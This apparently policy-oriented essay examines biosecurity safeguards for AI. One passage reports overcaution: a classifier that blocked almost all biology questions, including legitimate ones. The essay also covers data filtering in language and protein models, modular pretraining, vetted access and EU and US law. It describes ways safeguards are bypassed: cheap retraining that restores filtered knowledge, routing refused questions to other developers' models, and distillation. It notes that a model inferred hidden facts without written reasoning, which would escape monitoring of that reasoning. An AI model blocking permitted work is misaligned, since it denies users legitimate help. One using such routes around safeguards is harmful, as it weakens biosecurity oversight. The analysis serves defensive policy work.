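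This does not necessarily conflict with *Deep Ignorance*, because different developers have different safeguards available. Anthropic keeps its weights private and can screen users' questions and the model's answers. If that screening works, leaving the knowledge in the model adds little risk. A developer that publishes its weights cannot screen how others use the model, so it may reasonably accept losing more useful biology in exchange for a safeguard that is harder to remove.

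### Biological models

Protein models learn from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, much as language models learn from text. Researchers hide parts of a sequence and train the model to guess them. Developers usually publish the weights, so their choice of data is one of the few safeguards they have.

The developers of two well-known biological models left viral data out of training. ESM3-open, a protein model, was trained without a large set of viral proteins. Evo 2, a genome model, was trained without viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. The exclusion made ESM3-open much worse at predicting the effects of changes to viral proteins, with little loss on other proteins. The effect on Evo 2 was harder to determine because nobody had an otherwise identical model trained with the missing genomes included.

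According to the AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), developers have sometimes cited data filtering to justify publishing their model weights.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), including researchers from the Institute and the University of Oxford, made the missing comparison in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. At each of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, they trained one protein model on all the data and others on data without viral proteins. All the models had the same design and amount of training.

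The researchers tested how well models guessed hidden parts of proteins and predicted the effects of changes to a protein. They also checked whether a model's internal workings revealed which parts of a protein, though far apart in its sequence, touch when it folds. Filtering made the models worse on all three tests for viral proteins, and the decline was generally greater in larger models.

The second test shows the pattern best. Its score is the correlation between predictions and laboratory results, with 1 meaning that the rankings agree perfectly. On viral proteins, the largest model trained on unfiltered data scored 0.196 higher than the smallest, but the gain was only 0.071, or 36% as much, when viral data was left out of training. On other proteins, the gain was about 0.23 with or without filtering, so the filtered models kept almost all the benefit of greater size except on viruses.

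Performance on non-viral material also hardly changed on the first test. On the third, the two largest filtered models scored 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points higher than their unfiltered counterparts on non-viral proteins. Learning about viruses apparently helped these models little with anything else.

The losses varied widely between groups of viruses, though. At the largest size, a single group accounted for more than three quarters of the measured loss on the first test. For some other groups, predictions of the effects of changes barely got worse. One explanation is that even the unfiltered models were poor at many viruses, so filtering had little ability to remove. A regulator should therefore not take an average loss on "viral tasks" as evidence that a filter weakened the model on the viruses that matter.

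For a similar reason, filtering looks less effective than it is when tested on small models. On the second test, its effect was statistically significant only in models with at least 650 million parameters. A developer that tested a filter on a small, cheap model might wrongly conclude that it had no effect.

Further training on the removed data restored almost all the lost performance. The cost rose with model size but was under $80 even for the largest model. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering alone is not a robust safeguard and may need support from controls on access to the models or the data.

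The researchers trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, used a single model design, and stopped training earlier than that design's original developers had. The effect of filtering was still growing when training ended, so a longer run might have shown a larger effect. Nobody has yet determined how much a lower score on these tests reduces the risk of harm.

### Broad and narrow exclusions

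Maiwald and colleagues also compared filters of different breadth. The broadest removed all viral proteins and any others that closely resembled them, which made up 4.8% of the entries in the collection. The narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect people, or 0.11% of the entries.

At 650 million parameters, the broad filter removed about 42 times as many entries as the narrow one but had only 1.6 times the effect on viral proteins as a whole, so the narrow filter had much more effect per entry removed. However, the broad filter's advantage grew with model size, and nobody trained a 3-billion-parameter model with the narrow filter.

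The narrow filters mostly affected the model's ability with the kinds of virus whose data they removed, and left its ability with others largely intact. This is useful to a developer who knows exactly which viruses are dangerous, but if the list is incomplete, the filters do little to protect against the dangerous viruses it omits.

The finding also bears on the Biosecurity Data Levels, which rest on the assumption that a model's abilities stay close to the information in its data. That mostly held for these protein models, which didn't make up for a missing group of viruses by generalising from other groups. This is the best evidence so far that withholding a well-chosen category of biological data would limit what a model can do. But it comes from one design, and from sequences rather than the laboratory measurements that the strictest levels would cover.

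### The National Academies' objection

The National Academies questioned whether risky data points can be identified in advance, because it is hard to tell which features of the training data lead a neural network to a particular prediction. This doubt applies directly to filtering. For example, a developer might want a model that cannot predict what would make a virus more virulent but can still predict that a virus used to deliver a vaccine is harmless. If nobody can tell which data points matter only for the first prediction, the developer has to exclude large amounts of data, which hinders research.

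Later experiments are consistent with the first part of this argument. Every team removed a category, such as medicine or viral proteins, and none tried to find the individual items behind a dangerous prediction. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that their classifier identifies text about a subject, which is a stand-in for text that gives the model an ability. Some influential passages may not look relevant.

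The Academies' fears about the drawbacks of removing data look too pessimistic in one respect. Removing 8% of the documents did not measurably harm a language model's general knowledge, and removing every viral protein left a protein model about as good with all other proteins. The material removed can also be a fairly small share of the data.

But these experiments measured lost performance outside the excluded category, while the Academies were worried about losing useful predictions within it. Maiwald and colleagues counted any loss on viral proteins as a success for the filter, though a vaccine designer would see many of those losses as damage. Rathi and Radford likewise treated a model that knew no medicine as a good result. Nobody in these studies tried to make a model worse at the dangerous uses of virology but not the beneficial ones, which the Academies thought was impossible.

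The objection is therefore still strong for virologists and much weaker for everyone else. A sensible response would be to give most people a filtered model and let approved virologists use a complete one. That would require the developer to maintain at least two models.

### A risk that no single document carries

None of these studies dealt with aggregate hazards, and scoring documents separately is a poor way to find them. A filter that removes only documents whose own scores exceed a threshold will keep every document in a set that scores below it, whatever they reveal together. The keystone principle would require at least one of them to score above the threshold, but the scorer would need information about the rest of the set.

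The pieces of an aggregate hazard may look exactly like thousands of other papers on the same techniques. Lowering the filter's threshold enough to catch the pieces would remove all of those papers too.

Models can learn from scattered pieces. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, could manage some basic French even though its developers had trained it on English documents. It learned from short French phrases scattered through the English text. A document filter would probably have kept most of those pages, but a token filter could have removed the phrases because each one is recognisably French. The harmless pieces of a hazardous method can't be recognised in this way, so finer filtering would not help.

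Chen and colleagues, like Rathi and Radford, suggest that instead of scoring by subject, developers could estimate how much each item in the training data contributes to a dangerous ability, then remove the most influential items. This might find an important paper that looks innocuous. It could still fail when pieces have substitutes. If two papers supply the same missing step, removing only one changes nothing, so a method that considers them one at a time may rate both as unimportant.

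The tests used to judge filters have a related weakness. Most of their questions cover a single fact, so a filtered model could get them all wrong and still have learned every harmless piece of a hazard the question writers never considered. A better experiment would use a harmless task that requires facts from several unrelated fields. Researchers could remove different facts from the training data of matched models and see which models can still complete the task. That would show whether a model can work out the missing facts and how many a filter has to remove.

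### Whole topics, keystones and removable parts

Removing a whole topic is the crudest option, but unlike a precise filter, it can remove aggregate hazards that no one has identified. If all the pieces of a hazard lie within virology, a filter that removes virology will remove them all. The filter fails when the pieces come from different fields, as both Bostrom and Lewis et al. thought they often would. For example, a developer could remove virology but leave in the general laboratory technique that made a result usable.

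A developer could remove only the documents that contain the keystone, the piece that is hardest to replace. Honest users would lose much less this way. However, somebody first has to work out the combination and identify the right piece, and the list of such pieces would need close protection. The National Academies' objection applies fully here, because this approach depends on knowing exactly which items matter.

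A keystone is also harder to remove when it appears in many documents. Suppose 20 documents contain it and the filter has a 95% chance of catching each one, independently of the others. The chance that at least one copy survives is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. With 100 copies, it is over 99%. One copy may not be enough for a model to learn from, but better models tend to need fewer copies. Keystone removal is therefore most plausible for a new finding that appears in very few places, and it may be easier to control the data on such a finding before developers get it.

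The third approach is to let the model learn the sensitive material, but in a part of the network that the developer can take out. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM, which adds a small module to each layer of the network for every restricted subject. When the model trains on virology, for example, the algorithm always adjusts the virology module but only sometimes adjusts the shared parts of the network. Most of what is specific to virology therefore ends up in the module. To produce a model without virology, the developer leaves that module out.

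The researchers tested GRAM on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, using a model with 800 million parameters. With complete labels, GRAM removed subjects about as well as filtering did and preserved the rest. It was also much more resistant to attempts to restore a subject than a method that removes subjects from finished models. In another experiment, GRAM performed similarly to filtering at every size from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, although the researchers trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes.

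GRAM saves mainly on training. A developer who relied on filtering would have to train five models to offer five versions with different subjects removed, while GRAM needs only one training run. This would make the two-model solution for virologists much cheaper.

GRAM also worked better than filtering when labels were missing. Roland and colleagues measured what a model still knew about a restricted subject as the fraction of an ordinary model's training that would have produced the same performance, so a lower figure means better removal. After they removed half the labels, the figure was 0.85 with filtering and 0.60 with GRAM. A filter leaves unlabelled virology text in the training data, and the whole model learns from it. With GRAM, the virology module has already specialised in the subject and seems to absorb much of the unlabelled text.

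That result is promising for documents a classifier misses. It probably doesn't extend to the harmless pieces of an aggregate hazard, because nothing about them would draw them into a module. A technique used throughout science would stay in the shared part of the network, where every user could reach it. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that when an unwanted ability overlaps heavily with a wanted one, it may be impossible to separate them.

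They also don't know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant, or whether the trend continues in the largest models. They also caution that the method would complicate a production system that developers may prefer to keep simple. Unlike a filtered model, the complete version includes the restricted modules, so a thief who copied it would get them too. A developer that wanted to publish the weights would have to delete those modules first.

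Removable parts would, however, let developers control some combinations. Four modules can be on or off in 16 ways, and in the experiment adding modules did not weaken the ones already in use. A company that approved users for each module separately might give someone two that are hazardous together, repeating the mistake of reviewing items one at a time. But developers could test each of the 16 combinations before anyone gets access, whereas nobody could test every combination of documents in a training set.

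## Safeguarding a model that can combine the pieces itself

Even a well-filtered model can end up with a fact that its developer removed from the training data. It may infer the fact during training from hints scattered through the remaining text. A user or search engine may also supply the fact later, and the model then only has to apply it.

### Inferring a fact that no document states

In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein, Choi and colleagues tested inference with a harmless puzzle. They replaced the names of five famous cities (Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos) with labels such as "City 50337" and fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 short statements per city. Each statement gave the distance or compass direction between a labelled city and another place, nearly always a named city at least 2,000 kilometres away.

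One distance places a city somewhere on a circle. A second distance usually narrows the location to two points, and a third determines which is right. The researchers had shifted each distance at random by up to 200 kilometres, so even a careful person with a map would need more than three. No statement identified the city, so a filter that deleted every document linking "City 50337" to Paris would have deleted nothing.

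The fine-tuned models named the right city 56% of the time. They could also use what they had inferred to answer questions about food in the unnamed city. They gave the right dish an average probability of 57%, compared with 20% for guessing, even though the four wrong answers came from neighbouring countries. The models answered without writing out any reasoning, so monitoring their written reasoning would not have revealed the inference.

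GPT-3.5 did no better than the baseline when the researchers put up to 200 of the statements in its prompt instead of training it on them. They did not let it reason step by step, and doing so might have helped. But the result suggests that the models worked out the cities during training rather than simply recalling the statements when asked.

Another task used coin flips, with one flip per training document. A person needs at least 122 flips to tell a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time and be right nine times in ten. Treutlein and colleagues could tell which coin 22 of 24 fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 had trained on from the probabilities the models gave. Yet every version favoured 80% when asked to choose, so the models had learned the pattern but couldn't report it reliably.

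The researchers chose famous cities because the test failed with others. GPT-3.5 gave Istanbul when the right answer was Ankara, even after training on distances to nearby Turkish cities. It could tell Paris from London but had trouble telling it from a small French town. It also did poorly, though better than chance, at identifying two mathematical functions from mixed, unlabeled examples. Treutlein and colleagues concluded that the models of 2024 were unlikely to infer anything dangerous this way, because that would take much more complex reasoning.

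The puzzle was also easier than most aggregate hazards would be. The training data contained only clues, a label tied them together, and the instructions explained that the labels stood for cities. GPT-3.5 had already learned a great deal about Paris and only had to connect a new name to it. Working out a method that nobody has written down would require expert synthesis rather than this kind of association. Still, the experiment disproves the assumption that a model cannot learn a fact unless it is stated in one of its training documents.

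Stronger models probably do this more reliably. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that the researchers gave to both, although the two models may differ in more than size. Both are now several generations old, so their failures are weak evidence that a model released in 2026 would also fail. A developer that relies on filtering should run a similar harmless test on its own model.

### Facts supplied after training

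Using a supplied fact is easier for a model than inferring one. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models, which had done no better than chance on the stricter test of hazardous knowledge, could still use such knowledge when a document or search tool provided it. Filtering had removed facts but left the general ability to read a technical passage and apply it, without which a model would be of little use.

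Adding circuit breaking gave some protection. This method trains a finished model so that hazardous material scrambles its internal processing. It complements filtering because it can work on material from any source, including a document the user has just pasted in. But none of the tested defences withstood an attacker who could both retrain the model and supply it with documents.

Filtering therefore protects least against an aggregate hazard whose pieces are all public, since a search can return any of them. The remaining difficulty is knowing which pieces to look for and how they fit together.

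Current models seem to be weaker at combining the pieces than at gathering them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which expert teams used its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2. The model was very good at literature review and computational analysis but poor at judging what was new and which technical details mattered. Quist would have recognised those judgments as the value an expert compiler adds. In a scenario involving viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said that without the model they could not have finished within the 16-hour limit, so an expert can evidently supply much of the missing judgment. Mowshowitz doubts that exercises like this would give advance warning of a model that can do this work without an expert.

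### What each safeguard has to go on

Developers add further safeguards when they release a model, each relying on different evidence. The model can refuse a request, and a classifier, usually a smaller AI system, can check the user's question or the model's answer, but both judge one exchange at a time. Account-level review covers what a user has done over weeks or months. With vetted access, the developer checks who users are before letting them use the model.

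| Safeguard | Evidence | Works best when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals and classifiers | One exchange | The request is hazardous by itself | The same request can come from a vaccine designer or someone who means harm |
| Account-level review | A user's exchanges over time | The pattern reveals the aim | It needs stored conversations and often acts after the model has helped |
| Vetted access | Identity, employer and stated purpose | Honest users have institutions to vouch for them | It excludes people without such backing, and an approved user can still do harm |

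A person may pursue a harmful aim through many requests that each look harmless. A classifier that evaluates each exchange separately can miss that aim, just as a journal editor who sees only one paper can miss the danger of combining it with others.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives a simple example from fraud. An app studio ran more than 4,700 AI personas on dating apps that it advertised as fully human, and in two weeks the personas talked to at least 25,000 people. The studio's instructions to the model resembled those for an ordinary companion chatbot. According to Anthropic, no single exchange revealed the deception.

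A longer record of requests helps identify users who mean harm, but it may not help enough. Suppose one user in a million means harm, and such a user is twice as likely as an honest one to make each of twenty requests. A single request raises the odds of harmful intent only to about two in a million. If the requests are independent evidence, all twenty multiply the odds by 2²⁰, or about a million, so the user is about as likely to mean harm as not.

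But the requests are not independent. A virologist who asks one question about viruses will ask the other nineteen for the same innocent reason. If the twenty requests provide only as much evidence as three independent ones, the odds of guilt rise to eight in a million, and a reviewer who acted on them would accuse 125,000 honest users for every guilty one. The reviewer needs other evidence, such as where the virologist works and who approved her project, because reading more of her questions would not fix this.

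### One model under two sets of rules

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released a single model under two names. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos 5.2, which has more permissive safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

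This resembles giving most people a filtered model and approved virologists a complete one, except that both groups use a model with the same knowledge. The developer trains it once and can adjust the safeguards in weeks. The disadvantage is that someone who gets past Fable's safeguards can use all of the model's capabilities, whereas a filtered model contains less of the dangerous knowledge.

An earlier version, Fable 5, shows how much difference the adjustments make. Anthropic launched it with a classifier that blocked almost all biology questions, and the system passed the blocked questions to Opus 5, a less capable model. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported a swift backlash from AI researchers. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company knew the classifier would block many legitimate questions, but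 refining it first would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months.

Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules with advice from experts, and released a retrained version in August. In the company's tests, the new version sent biology questions to the weaker model, Opus 5, about 85% less often. People could ask about their lab results or a biology course with far fewer interruptions. The classifier still sent questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

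The blocking probably matters much less outside biology. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on a test of scientific research tasks and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. The company attributes the gap to the safeguards. But an average over many sciences can hide a large loss for virologists, just as an average over all viruses hid differences between filtered protein models.

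### Five cases of uncertain intent

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes five cases in which working scientists used Claude for research that could also support biological weapons. It does not name their institutions or countries, or claim that they meant harm. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* attributed this caution partly to the company's uncertainty about the scientists' aims. None of the five cases involved Fable or Mythos.

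The first began when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The research might have contributed to vaccines, but the plan was to do it at a military institute, so Anthropic investigated further. It found a platform that served dozens of life scientists in places where the company does not offer its models. Anthropic closed the accounts, but the operator returned within days. The platform later used other companies' more permissive models for questions that Claude would refuse. Users can therefore get around one developer's safeguards by using another developer's model.

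In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. The classifiers kept the researcher from using the stronger models for this work, and Anthropic judged that the weaker ones had given mainly clerical help with analysing data and designing studies.

Classifiers did little in the other three cases. In one, a user had Opus 5 draft an entire grant application in about an hour. The request got through because the project was about weakening a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen the trait involved. Opus 5 also answered questions that Fable 5 would not, so passing a question to a weaker model can still give the user a lot of help. The last two cases concerned new compounds that might become either medicines or poisons. The classifier let most of this work through because Anthropic had designed it to keep novices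 from making known weapons.

Anthropic concluded that a classifier cannot reliably identify intent in highly technical dual-use research, and the cases support this conclusion well. It wants to offer the most advanced biological capabilities only to trusted users, with checks on accounts and institutions and enough stored data to detect misuse. This recommendation is also plausible, but outsiders cannot examine the conversations, and Anthropic already runs the kind of programme it recommends.

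In the last two cases, Anthropic closed the accounts for breaking its rules on where people may use Claude, so it did not have to decide whether the biology was acceptable. A scientist doing the same work in a permitted country might well qualify for vetted access. Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity associated with institutions in adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

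Vetting cannot establish intent either. The report cites Biopreparat, a Soviet weapons programme with thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive work. Such a scientist could have passed an identity check and an interview while answering honestly. Checking the employer as well would help, but only if people outside a small circle knew the employer's purpose.

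Trusted groups also need some monitoring. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in the company's own safeguards. Anthropic could check the conversations afterwards only because it still had the transcripts. It used a model to search them, and the model flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from the company's own teams and 378 from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of its contractors.

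### Matching access to the tool

Carter and Butchello wrote their framework for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security organisation. It covers biological AI tools rather than general language models, and draws on interviews with developers and funders who had introduced or considered access controls. The checks on a user get stricter as the tool's risk rises, and also depend on how much of the tool the user gets.

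A model's code shows how it works, so someone who also has the training data and enough computing power can build an equivalent model. Someone with the code and weights has the finished model and can alter it, remove its safeguards and pass it on. A hosted model stays on the developer's computers. Its users get only its answers, and the developer can monitor use and keep the safeguards in place. The framework therefore allows looser checks for hosted use than for downloading the same tool. It would have developers release a tool fully to everyone only if its potential for misuse is very low.

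Some developers already work this way. Google DeepMind lets anyone use a hosted version of AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures, but only people who can show an academic or other non-commercial affiliation may download the weights.

Hosting can also widen access, because scientists don't need powerful computers to use a hosted tool. Carter and Butchello want funders to provide free or cheap computing to developers who follow suitable access procedures. Unlike most biosecurity proposals, this would give developers a practical reason to cooperate.

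The framework rates each tool separately, so it could miss risks that arise when someone uses several together. For example, a language model might choose a target from the literature and pass it to a specialised biological model, although neither could do the whole job alone. A few of the people NTI interviewed thought that hosting, with basic identity checks, could make it harder for language models to use biological tools on their own.

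Carter and Butchello also think a developer can sometimes safely publish the code and data if training the model would cost too much for most people. That protection weakens as computing gets cheaper, so developers should not expect it to last.

### What the controls cost

The most obvious drawback is blocked research. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed after isolating a toxic component of snake venom. A classifier that blocked toxicology would probably have blocked much of that project. Live vaccines raise the same difficulty, because their makers have to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against.

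The loss of privacy comes mainly from account-level review. Anthropic keeps Mythos conversations for 30 days by default for safety monitoring, and a drug company's conversations may contain its most valuable secrets. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) presented that September's release partly as a response to customers' complaints about data retention and safeguards. Anthropic is also preparing a system that would run automated checks on records stored by the customer. Anthropic would not hold those records, so an investigator following up an alert would presumably need the customer's cooperation.

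The September report gives scientists another reason for caution. Anthropic points out that researchers accidentally disclose secrets with defensive value, so AI companies can learn things that governments do not know. Anthropic shares some findings with the authorities, which may help biosecurity, but it means that a private company decides which unpublished research looks suspicious enough to report.

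Access is also unequal. An established laboratory can fill in the forms and name an institution to vouch for it, but an independent scientist may not have one. Anthropic's separate subscription plan for scientists requires applicants to lead research at an academic or non-profit institution, even though the plan does not include access to Mythos. The NTI framework calls for transparent and consistent criteria that legitimate users in unusual circumstances can meet. Applying such criteria is harder than checking for a university email address, and the developer has to pay for the extra work.

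Hosted access can disappear as well. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic suspended access to Mythos 5. According to Anthropic, it restored access for a set of US organisations after the government lifted export controls and gave its approval. A foreign hospital that had built its research around the model could have lost access through no fault of its own.

### When anyone can download the weights

An open-weight model avoids nearly all of these drawbacks. Researchers can keep confidential data on their own computers, don't need a company's approval, and cannot lose access to a copy they already have. O'Brien and colleagues, who work on making such models safer, credit them with greater transparency, more open research and less concentration of power.

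Openness also helps safety research. Treutlein and colleagues had to fine-tune GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through OpenAI's service, without access to the architecture, original training data or fine-tuning algorithm. They could not tell how much of GPT-4's advantage came from its size, and wanted to study a single family of models instead. O'Brien's team published its filtered and unfiltered models so that others could examine what filtering had changed. Outsiders would have struggled to do comparable work on a model they could reach only through a website.

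A developer who releases a model's weights loses every safeguard in the table above. The user can remove a classifier, nobody reviews the account, and an approved user can pass the weights to anyone. Filtering the training data remains more effective after release, but the user can still supply documents or train the model further. The developer should therefore test the model with search and relevant documents before release, because testing only its recall would underestimate what people can do with it.

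Keeping the weights private does not preserve these safeguards indefinitely, because a rival can train its own model on a closed model's answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic found that distillation can help a model gain dangerous biological abilities even when the answers contain little biology, and that the original model's safeguards do not carry over to the new model. Anthropic's report gives no figures for the biological effect, so its size is uncertain.

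Open models also catch up through ordinary development. In 2025 O'Brien and colleagues estimated that they were six to twelve months behind closed ones. The gap may have changed since then, and it may differ in biology. If it is similar, limiting the strongest closed model to vetted users delays wider access to its capabilities by about a year at most, unless the developers of open models filter their data or hold something back.

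That time may be worth having if defenders use it, for example to improve screening of synthetic DNA orders. But blocking a virologist's questions becomes hard to justify once she can download an equally good model that will answer them.

The case for publishing weights is therefore strongest when a model adds little to what people can already download. When it adds a lot, hosting it first is more cautious, because the developer can still publish the weights later but cannot take them back once they are out. Developers who follow this rule should compare their model with a fixed baseline as well as with the last open model, so that they notice when small increases in capability add up to a large one.

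## Setting legal duties for AI developers

Developers that filter their data or check their users usually do so by choice, and can stop. Legislators have begun to turn some of these practices into legal duties. The main laws in Europe and the United States require developers to describe their data, test their models or publish safety plans. None requires developers to assess what the pieces of information in their training data make possible when combined.

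### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules on training data. Article 53 requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, to record where their training data came from, how they cleaned and filtered the data, and how they looked for unsuitable sources. They must also publish a summary of the training content. In the European Commission's template for the summary, issued in July 2025, companies list their main datasets, and most also list the top tenth of the websites they scraped, ranked by how much data they took from each.

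The summary mainly helps copyright owners find out whether a developer used their work. It may show that a model was trained on a site with millions of scientific papers, but not what someone could learn by combining them. The private records could be more useful, because a regulator might treat hazardous sources as unsuitable. But the Act doesn't define "unsuitable" that way, and a company can comply by describing each source separately.

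Developers of the most powerful models have further duties under Article 55. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

Companies can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. According to the European Commission, its chapters on transparency and copyright cover compliance with Article 53, and its chapter on safety and security covers Article 55. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), includes chemical and biological weapons among the risks that companies must always consider. If a company judges a risk unacceptable, it has to reduce the risk before going further. It can do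 this by filtering the training data, as ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes, but the code does not require filtering. The law firm BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists other options, such as changing the model's behaviour or releasing it in stages.

Article 55 can still cover a hazard that arises only when facts are combined, because the developer has to assess what the model can do, however it gained the ability. Whether this works in practice depends on the tests, since a company that asked its model only about single facts could miss the hazard and honestly report finding nothing.

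Many biological models fall outside these rules. The Commission's guidelines generally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ calculations and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. A model that generates genomes would not normally qualify, however much computing its developer used.

The EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and access to models for evaluation, and it can require companies to correct problems, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A recent amendment postponed the separate rules on high-risk AI systems to December 2027, according to the European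 Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

The EU AI Office may not have enough staff to use its powers well. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the policy group Pour Demain, which found the projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 staff for general-purpose models by 2030. A short-staffed office will probably check forms more often than it judges whether a company tested for the right combinations, because checking a form takes far less work.

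### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers "frontier" models, which are general-purpose models trained using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Before releasing one, the developer must publish a report about it. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

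SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by the harm a model might contribute to, including by giving expert-level help with a biological weapon that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. It doesn't require developers to filter, list or assess their training data. As in Europe, a developer that took this risk seriously would look for dangerous combinations, but developers design their own assessments.

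The definition also makes an exception for the risk from information in a model's answers if the same information is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than an AI model. If a model combines ten facts from ten public papers, a developer could argue that the exception covers the whole answer because each fact is public. A regulator could reply that nobody has published the ten facts selected, ordered and explained, so the answer is not available in a similar form. The regulator's reading seems closer to the wording, but if a court preferred the developer's, the law would not cover most aggregate hazards.

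A separate California law, AB 2013, does cover training data. Since January 2026, developers of generative AI have had to post a high-level summary of the datasets they used, including the sources and whether they cleaned the data. Like the European summary, the law responded more to worries about copyright and privacy than about weapons. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged it in court, arguing that it forces companies to speak and to disclose trade secrets.

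New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The bill legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that dropped this ban and brought the text close to California's. Large developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, and a new state office will oversee them. The Act does not require developers to assess training data either. The original ban would have addressed aggregate hazards more directly than anything now in force, although "unreasonable risk" would have been as hard to apply as the vague terms in the federal research policy.

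### Federal commitments and gaps

The US government relies on voluntary promises from AI developers. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that lets the government examine the most advanced models for up to a month before their release, if the developers agree (Newsday, 2026). On 29 September six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) went further and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI).

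*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. The companies are to monitor their models' capabilities during training and use, including biological and chemical risks. An internal team and an independent outside auditor each check that this monitoring works, and a committee of the board oversees everyone. None of the layers includes a duty about training data. The accord creates no legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

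In December the companies agreed on dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Date | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timeline for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have independent directors meet and check whether the company is keeping its promises |

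Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The minimum standards are the best opportunity to deal with aggregate hazards, because the companies haven't settled them yet. If the standards required an assessment of the training data as a whole, auditors could check that assessment. Otherwise, an auditor could truthfully report that every control works even though none was designed to find aggregate hazards.

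Federal law would not fill the gap. The Congressional Research Service says in its November 2026 overview that no single law governs biosafety and biosecurity. The only enforceable legal penalties fall under a programme that covers listed agents and toxins. Congress has also given no agency broad power to regulate AI.

The bills before Congress mostly concern other things. S. 4069 would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set standards to make biological datasets ready for AI, which would make them more useful for training without restricting who gets them. S. 3952 would have NIST develop AI standards and evaluation tools, and includes measures against the use of AI for biological and chemical threats, but the relevant part of the bill is headed "voluntary". S. 4363 would make the next national biodefence assessment consider the risks of engineering biology. Any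 of the three that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

The data standards under S. 4069 could have a larger effect than the bill's sponsors intended, because a common format makes scattered data easier to combine and so strengthens both useful and dangerous models. The standards could also include a field for the data's sensitivity, which would be much easier to add at the start than later.

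Developers have made their own proposals. In May 2026, OpenAI published a governance framework describing how it assesses and reduces several kinds of risk, including biological ones. The next month, Anthropic proposed that governments require developers to test their models, reduce catastrophic risks, publish their findings and answer to a government agency. It also wanted governments to prepare society for attacks that AI might make easier. As the Congressional Research Service summarises them, both proposals focus on what a finished model can do, and neither includes a duty to assess its training data.

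### A check on materials

Some safeguards still work after information has spread. A person who has a complete design for a virus, whether from a library or a model, may still need to order its DNA from a company that makes it, and the company can check both the sequence and the customer before shipping.

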